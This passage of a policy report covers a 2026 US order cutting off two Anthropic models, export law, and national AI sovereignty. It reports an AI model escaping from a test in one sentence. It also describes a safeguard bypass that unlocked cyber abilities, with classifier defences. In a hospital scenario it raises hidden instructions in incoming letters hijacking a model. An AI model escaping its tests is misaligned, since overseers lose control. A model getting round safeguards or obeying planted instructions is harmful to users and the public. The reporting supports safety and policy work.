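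The order disrupted some efforts to make the models safer. AISI lost access to systems while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Politicians in allied countries called for AI that the US government couldn't switch off.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

Officials told Fox Business that the bypass had unlocked Mythos's full cyber abilities. If so, anyone with a Fable account could have had a tool that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, and a shutdown within hours would be easy to defend. Semafor reported that the government also suspected a group linked to China had already used the method, which would strengthen the case for haste. But Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said that the White House had never raised the matter with it.

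Anthropic's own tests suggest a much smaller problem. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that less capable models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that all eight models tested on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it. More than 80 cyber security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but it named the models it had tested, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. The government kept its technical case private. On the public evidence, the bypass gave attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere. That counts against keeping the order in force for more than two weeks. It doesn't prove that officials were wrong to act on the Friday, when they had to decide in a day and the comparison was not yet complete.

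### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials in Washington on 15 June. Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. His second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes, allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees, and to restore access for its own foreign staff. The controls on Fable 5 remained, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

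Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first. The government knew who every Mythos 5 user was and could remove any of them. Fable 5 was for the general public, so its safety depended much more on the safeguards that Amazon had got around.

Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests or answers that look dangerous. Anthropic sets them to block many harmless requests as well, so that a trick that gets slightly past the limit will usually reach only harmless material. After the order, Anthropic trained an improved classifier that blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks programmers doing ordinary work more often. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

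CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This supports the company's position more than the government's, because the emergency is harder to explain if the old safeguards were already that strong. However, a strong system can still have one weak point that needs urgent repair.

Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved organisations while Anthropic negotiated wider access. In return, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the company promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and report malicious activity.

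Anthropic's own list of commitments is more specific. The company will give government testers early access to any model that significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to the model's safeguards, and will provide staff to help with the tests. It will tell officials quickly about serious bypasses of safeguards and patterns of misuse, and will give them computing power for testing and joint research. It also agreed to work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

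These promises are useful, and the government would probably have waited longer for them without the order. But Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its word. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. By September he was satisfied: "We trust Anthropic," he says in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). "They've done what we asked." A customer deciding whether to build a business on the next model would have to guess how long that trust will last.

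### What an "is-informed" letter does

Export controls usually work from a public list. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the goods, software and technology that need a licence for certain destinations, and companies check their products against the list. BIS can also bypass the list by sending one company an "is-informed" letter, usually in private, to tell it that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation.

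BIS had used such letters fairly often, mainly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that public rules often followed. The method suits that trade because a manufacturer ships costly machines to a few named buyers and can hold a delivery while officials consider it. Fable 5 had far too many users for BIS to license them one at a time, so the licence requirement in effect shut the model off.

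Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence for items at unacceptable risk of going to military intelligence users in countries of concern.

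Neither the military intelligence rule nor the 2018 Act fits the order comfortably. The rule concerns specific countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick's order covered Canadians and Britons too. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick questioning whether the department had followed the consultation process that the same section of the Act requires (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

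### Is using a model an export?

The larger legal problem is that it isn't clear that anything left the country. When someone in Toronto uses Fable 5, they send a question and receive an answer, but the model's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to remote use, which suggests that members thought existing law didn't cover it.

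Export controls cover some transfers inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in California, the law treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The concept fits Anthropic's foreign engineers, who may work directly with the model weights. But Rozenshtein (2026) observes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that barring them could remove some of the researchers best able to fix the fault.

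The government has two better arguments for extending controls to ordinary users. One concerns distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability this way, giving it access is much like handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* disputes this because the rules already deal with a similar case. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet giving the finished program to a foreigner in America isn't a deemed export.

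The other argument treats the model's answers as the export. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of those items are tools for cyberattacks, so a working exploit might qualify. This theory is more plausible, but it supports a narrower order than the one Lutnick sent. It would cover dangerous answers but not harmless ones, such as helping a Canadian with a spreadsheet. A ban on all foreign use would therefore depend on proof that the safeguards couldn't separate the two.

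An early lawsuit gave a court the chance to decide whether remote access is an export. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Its developers include Canadians working in Canada, and the company called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would also seek to suspend enforcement while the case continued. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, leaving little to suspend. No court appears to have ruled on the question since, so the government can still make the same claim against another company.

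BIS has since addressed a related problem on a firmer legal basis. Its interim rule of 19 November, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), concerns Chinese companies that rent computing power in foreign data centres. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Because the rule controls the shipment of chips, it avoids the argument over whether remote use is an export.

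Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip power used in export law. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also deleted the export category for AI model weights, which the Biden administration had created and the Trump administration never enforced. The US government therefore ended the year with tighter public rules on computing power but no published control on models, and it still relies on private letters for those.

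### Anthropic's case for a power to block releases

Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to the standard behind it. It argued that a narrow bypass shouldn't be enough to recall a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. No developer can yet make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass, so applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

The company did not object to state control as such. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had made the same case in an essay days before the letter arrived, proposing that officials be able to stop a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with protection against political favouritism.

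Sacks has long accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain rules that suit it. A large company can afford the cost of regulation more easily than a start-up can, and a general law would bind Anthropic's competitors too. Anthropic had also said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous to release widely. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus as saying that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

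Still, the June order shows why a fair process matters even to people who want strong controls. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over limits on the military use of its models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the dispute. Officials may well have acted only on the security evidence, but they could not show this with a private letter and no published standard.

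A statute would need some measure of how serious a bypass is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on four questions:

- How much can an attacker do with the bypass that existing tools don't already allow?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn the bypass into an attack?
- How easily can someone learn the method?

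Legislators could attach consequences to the answers. They could give a company a few weeks to repair a narrow bypass that adds little to existing tools, but require it to suspend a model at once if a simple and widely known trick unlocked most of the model's attack abilities. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would have scored low on the first question. But the companies shouldn't decide the final scores, since they would be grading their own products.

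Congress has begun to consider a power of this kind. In July, after an OpenAI model escaped from a test, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" (DW, *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models*, 2026). Lieu had also signed the June letter questioning Lutnick's order, so he evidently wants the power to exist, but with a proper legal basis.

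### Staged release to trusted partners

The state can also control who gets a model first without banning it. In a staged release, the developer shows a new model to the government, then gives it to selected organisations that defend important systems, and opens it to the public only after those organisations have had time to find and repair flaws in their systems. This gives defenders the head start argued for earlier, and the June executive order provides for it on a voluntary basis.

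Anthropic had already voluntarily limited Mythos to chosen partners. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told officials who those partners were. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" and hoped for a wider release within weeks. According to Axios, it also complained that the government's reviews were not sustainable.

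These arrangements are formally voluntary, but companies have seen what might happen if they refuse. An administration official told Axios in June that any future model more capable than Mythos would have to go through the government before release. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the route in the executive order. The threat probably makes staged release more reliable, but it also endangers the trust that voluntary testing relies on. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warned that the June order could discourage laboratories from being open with the government.

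Choosing the partners is also hard. A large bank with its own security laboratory can use a new model immediately, whereas a rural water company may have nobody who can use it. Firms on the list also get early access to a product their competitors can't buy. If the list includes only American organizations, foreign hospitals running the same software must wait for fixes that others may not share. Early access does the most good if the first users must report the software flaws they find to its maintainers, so that everyone gets the fix.

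### China's approvals and draft export controls

China has required state approval for public AI services since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. The measures commit the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". Before offering a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a company must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Companies that only do research or use a model internally are exempt, so developers can still experiment.

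A technical standard from February 2024 shows what the assessment covers. Developers must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it shouldn't answer. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a second set, which includes questions about politics and history, so a developer can't pass by making the model avoid every sensitive subject.

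This gives companies a clearer idea of what to expect than Anthropic had in June. But the approval mainly controls what the Chinese public can read and does little to limit what a model can do to a computer network. It did not stop Z.ai from publishing the weights of GLM-5.2, which has patchy safeguards against cyber misuse.

China's commerce ministry moved closer to the American concern on 16 October 2026, when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or research papers would be exempt, and other open-source exports would go through a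 simplified licensing process. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

Lutnick's order treated remote use as an export and so cut off ordinary customers abroad. The Chinese draft controls the technology itself but leaves remote use unrestricted, which keeps valuable know-how at home and protects Chinese companies' foreign sales. This approach does less to stop a foreign criminal from misusing a Chinese model online, so preventing misuse is probably not the draft's main purpose.

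### What control achieves when open models circulate

None of these American measures can limit the spread of open-weight models, as Mahmood concedes. He estimates that these models catch up with the frontier in three months on average, while UK AISI measured a somewhat longer lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Control over a closed model therefore mostly provides a few months' lead, and its value depends on who can use that time.

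Staged release uses Mahmood's three-month window fairly well, because defenders work with the new model while most attackers have to wait. The June order used it badly. For two weeks it cut off everyone's access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including that of the Glasswing partners who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws, while Kimi K2.7 remained available to download. The order's full 18 days took up a fifth of the window. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital's security team could not.

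There are still reasons to restrict closed models. The July tests of Kimi K3 showed that the best closed models remain well ahead of open-weight ones at the most serious kinds of attack, so a bypass that actually defeated a closed model's safeguards would give attackers capabilities they couldn't get from a download. Limits on foreign access might also slow the progress of open-weight models, because some laboratories appear to learn from closed models by distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and others of doing this. But Anthropic already bars users in China, so anyone copying its models from there is presumably using false accounts or intermediaries, and a nationality rule would be no easier to enforce against them.

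Controls on chips slow the training of new models by limiting a laboratory's computing power, but they do nothing about models that are already public. Nearly all of the most capable open-weight models are Chinese, so the Chinese government is best placed to intervene. If its draft rules take effect, a Chinese company might need a licence before publishing the weights of a new model that uses a listed technology. Beijing, unlike Washington, could then hold back a dangerous release before anyone had a copy.

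## Whether a state is safer owning its AI or sharing it with allies

Washington's order of June 2026 made no exception for allies. British users lost Anthropic's two newest models on the same evening as everyone else, and had no say in when access returned. Some politicians and researchers concluded that a state is secure only if it has enough AI of its own to manage without foreign suppliers. Others think almost no state can afford that, and would rather depend on several partners under better terms. Both groups take the risk of a cut-off seriously, so they disagree mainly about what a country should buy with a limited budget.

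### The case for owning more at home

A government can enforce its decisions only on people and machines within its reach. If a British ministry uses a model run by an American company, an American government order to cut off the service overrides the ministry's contract. The ministry could complain or sue, but its services would stay off in the meantime. If the machines, the model and the engineers are all under British control, the American government has no one it can order to shut the service down.

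MPs made this argument in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Science diplomacy* (2026), published on 7 July, a week after the US government lifted the order. Two days later the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, told the Commons that the order had proved "there is actually a kill switch", according to Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026). Ministers had been treating sovereignty as leverage, meaning that Britain can be secure without owning the whole stack if it has something other countries need. Onwurah replied that leverage "may not be sufficient", according to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*.

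The committee also wanted ministers to say which technologies Britain must control. The previous government had a framework for deciding which technologies to own, develop with partners or buy in, but Onwurah thought officials applied it too broadly to guide decisions. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had refused to publish a list because it would mean "telegraphing our specific vulnerabilities to hostile actors". The MPs answered that Russia and China probably know these already, while British companies are "in the dark" about what to build. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) reports their compromise of giving sensitive details in confidence to Parliament's intelligence committee. That seems right for a list of weak points, but it wouldn't help a start-up, which needs to know what the government will buy.

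The inquiry had concentrated on health, quantum technology and space since April 2025, so its conclusion about AI rests heavily on one order that lasted 18 days. That conclusion gained support in September, when the White House delayed AISI's access to new American models by 17 days, even though Britain is one of the United States' closest allies.

In the same week, Oxford researchers told Parliament that Britain hosts around 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%, or one-fortieth of what it hosts. Foreign cloud companies operate most of the rest through a "control plane", the software that starts machines, assigns them to customers and shuts them down. Amro Awad, one of the researchers, warned that if those companies or their governments restricted access, servers in British buildings "could become unusable" (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers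 warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026).

The gap between 4% and 0.1% is the best argument for the ownership view, because it shows how little a data centre's location reveals. But the Oxford team recommends that Britain keep sovereign control only over the computing that critical national functions need, and build advanced models in a consortium with other countries.

The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister and cabinet, reached a similar position. In a letter sent to the AI minister in July and published on 19 October, it warned that Britain could become a "high-value AI customer" with little influence over the technology. It asked for a national AI sovereignty plan showing "where national capability matters, where dependence is acceptable" and where Britain could lead. According to *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*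 (Koopman, 2026), the council proposed mapping the country's AI infrastructure, putting one official in charge of coordinating investment decisions, and strengthening skills, research and access to data. It also wanted trials of British models in public services, including health care and national security, with time on national supercomputers to run them. It said ministers should consider an open-source British model that the Alan Turing Institute has proposed, while keeping access to the best foreign models.

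The technology secretary and the Council for Science and Technology define sovereignty differently. In a March debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026), an MP quoted the technology secretary's definition, which was about Britain having what it needs to become "a global leader". The council's definition, as reported in EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026), includes staying resilient under pressure. A country with several famous AI companies that all rent American servers could meet the first definition but not the second.

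### What Britain and the EU are buying

Britain's main spending commitment on the chip layer is in the UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), from 8 June, four days before the American order. Its headline figure is over £1.1 billion, which divides as follows:

- £750 million for a supercomputer that will combine several kinds of chip, as part of the public network for researchers
- up to £150 million from the state-owned British Business Bank for a venture fund
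- £120 million for developing and testing new hardware
- £80 million for skills
- £18 million for research on hardware security

Those sums come to £1.118 billion. The plan also lists £400 million for specialised chips, but this is part of the £750 million supercomputer programme and so is already in the total. The government will commit the first £150 million in advance to buying new chips for running trained models, and spend another £250 million on specialised hardware later. It hopes British firms will win the contracts, but doesn't reserve the money for them.

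The plan is about hardware, and some of the press, including SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan*, overstates it by calling it the "AI sovereignty plan". A month after it came out, the Council for Science and Technology was still asking for a sovereignty plan. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, wrote in the plan's foreword that Britain would not try "to replicate every part of global supply chains". Even the venture fund has an American manager, Playground Global, which is opening its first office outside the United States to run it.

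The plan is sensible industrial policy, since Britain designs chips well but struggles to turn designs into large companies. It does less for security in the short run. The supercomputer will give researchers more capacity, but the plan doesn't provide for moving hospitals or ministries off foreign clouds. The hardware security money, 1.6% of the total, is the most directly connected to security because it supports work such as CHERI, a British processor design that blocks whole classes of software attack.

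The EU is attempting something much larger. At a meeting of EU leaders on 13 November, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres, for about €30 billion. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (November 2026) also reports her estimate that Europe needs at least €500 billion for its wider aim of technological sovereignty. Each centre would cost just over €4 billion on average, about five times as much as Britain's new machine.

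The programme had grown since February, when Chatham House put EU investment in computing infrastructure at €20 billion, about 5% of the $500 billion planned for the American Stargate project. Chatham House also expected Europe's dependence on American cloud companies to continue. The gigafactories could reduce that dependence if Europeans own the buildings and operate the control plane, but the gigafactories would still need imported chips.

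### The case for managed dependence

Advocates of sharing rarely dispute the Oxford figures, but they doubt that any affordable amount of domestic building would change them enough. The Tony Blair Institute calls full self-sufficiency "too expensive, too slow and, for most countries, simply impossible". The British government takes a similar view. Lord Leong, writing for the government to a fellow peer, said that no country can fully replicate the AI supply chain and that Britain should build resilience where it matters most. CNAS thinks that even the United States can't do everything alone.

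Tanner and colleagues, writing for Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies, call their alternative "managed interdependence". A government identifies who supplies each part of every layer of the stack. It decides which weaknesses it can realistically fix, finds second suppliers or partners for as many of the others as it can, and writes its standards and contracts so that it can switch suppliers. They warn that a government that skips this work and simply builds may end up with an expensive national system that is underused, performs worse than a foreign one, and is no more secure. Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly treats sovereignty as the ability to make real choices while depending on others.

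Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft fund both institutions, and the chipmaker TSMC also funds Brookings. These companies would lose business if governments built everything at home. The institutions disclose the donations and say they had no influence on the findings. The argument about cost is easy to check against budgets, but the suggestion that foreign suppliers can be as secure as domestic ones warrants more caution because the donors would like governments to believe it.

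Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four routes for middle powers, which are states with real AI capacity that can't match the United States or China across the whole stack. A state can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align itself with a superpower, share resources with similar countries, or hedge by combining suppliers. Each route relies on tools that can fail in their own ways.

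Using several AI suppliers works best as a hedge when a government's contracts require their products to be interchangeable. Chatham House also recommends setting up reserve funds and agreements with alternative suppliers before any crisis. A ministry then puts its own software between its services and the models, so that engineers can redirect requests if one supplier disappears. The number of suppliers matters less than the number of governments with jurisdiction over them. A hospital that can switch between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is well protected if one of them goes bankrupt, but not against US Commerce Department restrictions, which could apply to all three. Mixing American and Chinese suppliers would solve that problem but make both governments suspicious.

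**Treaties on access.** *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (University of Surrey, 2026) describes a white paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, who want governments to negotiate guarantees with each other because a commercial contract can't bind the supplier's government. Chatham House wants such agreements to state the conditions under which either side may suspend access. Even a clause requiring notice could help. If the June order had given hospitals and utilities 30 days' notice, most could have moved to an alternative. However, states rarely sign treaties without an exception for national security, which was the reason for the June order. Britain's 2025 technology deal with the United States didn't exempt British users from that order. A treaty would make a cut-off more embarrassing and probably slower, but a government in a hurry could still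 order one.

**Pooled compute.** Countries that can't each afford a leading computing centre can build one together, as the EU already does through its joint supercomputing programme. The Oxford researchers suggest that Britain, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea could develop advanced AI in a consortium like CERN, the particle physics laboratory, or Airbus. Members would need to agree on who gets the machines in an emergency, who may copy the weights and what happens when one government objects to a release. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Europe funded its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because it might lose the American GPS signal. Galileo is an encouraging precedent for shared ownership, but its first services began in 2016, 13 years after the formal decision to build it. An AI consortium would have to move faster, because a system that took that long would be outdated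 by the time it was ready.

A country can keep using an open-weight model it has downloaded even if the supplier cuts off access. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open-source AI critical for middle powers’ global standing* (2026) argues that Britain, Japan and European countries should make open-source AI a national priority instead of trying to build their own ChatGPT. Chatham House considers relying on foreign open models much better than relying on foreign closed ones, but still a form of dependence. Most of the best open models are Chinese, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States has considered restricting its own organisations' use of them. If it did so and asked allies to follow, the United States would control both an ally's main supply of AI and its fallback.

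**Leverage from scarce skills.** The World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* (2026) argues that national power increasingly comes from being indispensable in a specialised area. Its example is Taiwan, whose chipmaking the United States is spending nearly $12 billion to reproduce. The Netherlands has leverage through ASML's lithography machines. But leverage can attract pressure as well as deter it. The Dutch government restricted ASML's sales to China after years of American lobbying. A country can also lose its advantage when a foreign company buys it. Google bought the London start-up DeepMind in 2014 for around $500 million, and Chatham House now counts the sale as a major strategic loss. Britain's most relevant scarce skill today may be AISI's testing, which American companies have found useful. The testing didn't prevent the September interruption, but it may have helped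 end it.

Governments have mostly stayed aligned with the United States despite worrying about it. In late June 2026, the month of the Anthropic order, the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on secure supply chains for minerals, chips, compute and models that now has 24 signatories. France had initially opposed joining. Brookings attributes the EU's decision to middle powers not having built a framework of their own. The timing supports that reading, since European leaders chose to join even though they had just seen the US government switch off a product overnight.

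### The network of testing institutes

Allies already share testing more than any other part of the security function. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the work more accurately and drops "safety", a word the American government disliked.

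The network has run three joint tests. In the first, a 2024 trial, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 to see whether they could run the same tests and compare results. In the second, members tried two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They found that safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English and that people still had to check an AI system's grading of the answers. The third, in 2025, covered agents, with Singapore leading the tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information and Britain leading those on cyber security. The participants focused on how to test agents properly rather than on ranking the models.

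The joint tests have produced better methods and some evidence about languages, but they haven't led to agreement on whether a new closed model is safe to release. The language work may still be the most useful part for a small country. Kenya, for example, can't easily pay for a large institute, and American companies have little reason to test their safeguards as carefully in Kiswahili as in English.

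The network gives its members no right to obtain a model, and its American member can't promise that Washington will share one. The network therefore doesn't protect members from a cut-off, but the knowledge they gain through membership would help them choose and check a replacement.

### How five middle powers have chosen

Japan, South Korea, India, Canada and the United Arab Emirates each own some of their AI and depend on others for the rest, in different proportions. Most of the building programmes in the table come from Tanner and colleagues' full report for Brookings (2026). The sums cover different periods and purposes, and Japan's includes a lot of chip manufacturing, so they don't show which country is spending the most on AI.

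| Country | What it is building | Public money | Body responsible for AI security | Its powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | National research supercomputer ABCI 3.0, subsidised domestic cloud computing, Japanese-language models | Over ¥10 trillion for AI and chips together by fiscal 2030 | AI Safety Institute | Tests models and publishes guidance; can't compel developers. Ministries can investigate and advise under the AI Promotion Act, without fines |
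| South Korea | National foundation models from competing teams, domestic data centres, memory chips | About ₩10 trillion for AI in the 2026 budget | AI Safety Institute, with the science ministry as regulator | The institute tests and researches; the ministry can investigate, order corrections and impose small fines |
| India | Shared public computing, curated national data, Indian foundation models | $1.25 billion for the national AI programme | IndiaAI Safety Institute; CERT-In for cyber incidents | The institute has no power to compel; CERT-In can require reports of cyber incidents within six hours |
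| Canada | Public supercomputing and a fund that helps firms pay for compute | C$2 billion over five years, announced in 2024 | Canadian AI Safety Institute; Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Research, testing and advice by agreement |
| United Arab Emirates | The Stargate UAE campus, the open-weight Falcon models and the Arabic model Jais | No comparable total; state-backed investors supply much of the capital | Cyber Security Council | Sets national cyber policy; American partners make many security decisions at the data centres they run |

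The Emirates are the clearest example of the difference between owning AI infrastructure and controlling it. Under a 2024 agreement, the Emirati company G42 owns the physical infrastructure and Microsoft operates it, and an intergovernmental agreement backs up the security terms. The Oxford researchers worry about this kind of arrangement, but the Emirates chose it knowingly and got a great deal in return. Chatham House describes the country as "a valued partner, not a vassal state". Even so, the June order cut off Emirati users along with British ones.

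Japan has been more cautious. It buys American chips and cloud services, but has used its economic security law to designate cloud services as critical products and subsidise domestic capacity. That gives it a fallback without requiring Japanese companies to beat American ones. South Korea has gone further towards ownership. In 2025 it chose five teams to build national foundation models, and it makes much of the world's advanced memory. Of the five testing institutes, only South Korea's works alongside a regulator with AI-specific powers to order corrections. Yet one of the country's largest new data centres, at Ulsan, is a $5.1 billion project between SK Group and Amazon Web Services.

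Canada's plan puts public computing first, which Chatham House sees as a response to high costs and limited capacity at home. India relies more on its experience of running large public digital systems, such as its identity and payments networks, than on owning the most advanced hardware. All five countries commit large sums to building AI capacity, and they define those sums far more clearly than the powers of their security bodies. For example, it is much easier to find out how much Canada will spend on supercomputers than what would happen if its testers found a dangerous model.

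### A hospital loses its model

Suppose a group of hospitals uses a foreign model to summarise referral letters, draft reports and rank scans by urgency. The model handles 2,000 documents a day and cuts the staff time needed for each from ten minutes to four. Then the model's home government orders the developer to stop serving foreign customers.

With no replacement, the hospital's software starts returning errors within minutes. The worst failure may go unnoticed at first. If the software sorts scans by urgency and that function fails, the scans may appear in order of arrival, and a patient with bleeding on the brain waits behind several with sprained ankles until somebody notices. By morning the managers have told staff to work by hand. The group needs an extra 200 hours of work every day, which would take 25 full-time people it doesn't have. Delays grow, and the hospital postpones routine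 appointments to protect urgent ones.

The June order would have been less damaging than this, because it would not have affected a hospital still using one of Anthropic's older models. An order against all of a company's models, or all American models, would do the damage described here.

In the second design, the hospital also keeps an open-weight model on machines it controls. Engineers redirect requests to it, perhaps within a day if they have practised. The fallback is a little slower and makes more mistakes, so staff take an extra minute over each document. The hospital has to do most of the work beforehand. A trillion-weight model can fill 1,000 gigabytes, and an Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the hospital would need at least 13 chips to hold it, or in practice two servers of eight. A smaller model would be cheaper but less capable.

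Doctors must also test the fallback on the hospital's own cases, because different models fail on different patients, and a medical regulator may want to see the evidence. They have to repeat the tests whenever the hospital changes its software. The model reads letters from outside, so the hospital also needs to know whether hidden instructions in a letter could hijack it. The hospital must also control the machines the fallback runs on, because a fallback on the same American cloud as the main model would be lost along with it.

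In the third design, the hospital already uses a domestic model on domestic machines, so the order has no effect that evening. The hospital could have trouble later if the same dispute stops deliveries of chips and spare parts, but the machines would last for years. If the domestic model is weaker than the foreign one, though, staff lose a little time on each document, even when nobody has cut off access.

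Rough arithmetic shows how the designs compare. If staff spend *t* extra seconds on each document because the domestic model is weaker, the hospital loses 365 × 2,000 × *t* ÷ 3,600 hours a year, or about 203 hours for each extra second. The table assumes that *t* is ten seconds, that the fallback takes a day to start, and that a cut-off lasts either 18 days, as in June, or two years.

| Cut-off | Foreign model only | Foreign model with fallback | Domestic model |
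|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days, once every five years | 720 hours lost a year | 153 | 2,028 |
| Two years, once every ten years | 14,600 | 2,450 | 2,028 |

If cut-offs are short and rare, the domestic model is the worst of the three choices unless it is nearly as good as the foreign one. It beats the fallback only if staff lose less than a second per document by using it. If a government fears a long break with its main supplier, the domestic model comes out slightly ahead even if staff lose ten seconds per document. The fallback does well in both cases, and avoids nearly four-fifths of the loss in the first.

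These averages understate the case for ownership. Losing 200 hours on the first day of a crisis may lead to deaths, while losing ten seconds on each document is a nuisance. Cut-offs are also most likely during a serious quarrel between governments, when a hospital may face cyberattacks too. But the table leaves out the price of building a national model, which would have to serve many more organisations than one hospital group to be worth it.

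Some services need more than a fallback. Military command and intelligence analysis systems can't be down for a day while engineers switch models, and they may hold data that no foreign company should see. Chatham House recommends that hedging states build independence in defence, essential infrastructure and sensitive government services, and accept dependence elsewhere. For a hospital's paperwork, a tested fallback on local machines is probably a better use of money than full independence.

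### What an owner has to guard and test

CSET notes that discussions of sovereign AI often neglect security. A state that rents a model leaves much of the security work to the developer. If it builds its own, it creates a new target for thieves and has to protect the weights, the training data and the people with access to both. A national model trained on health records would be especially attractive to thieves, because a model can sometimes reveal parts of its training data.

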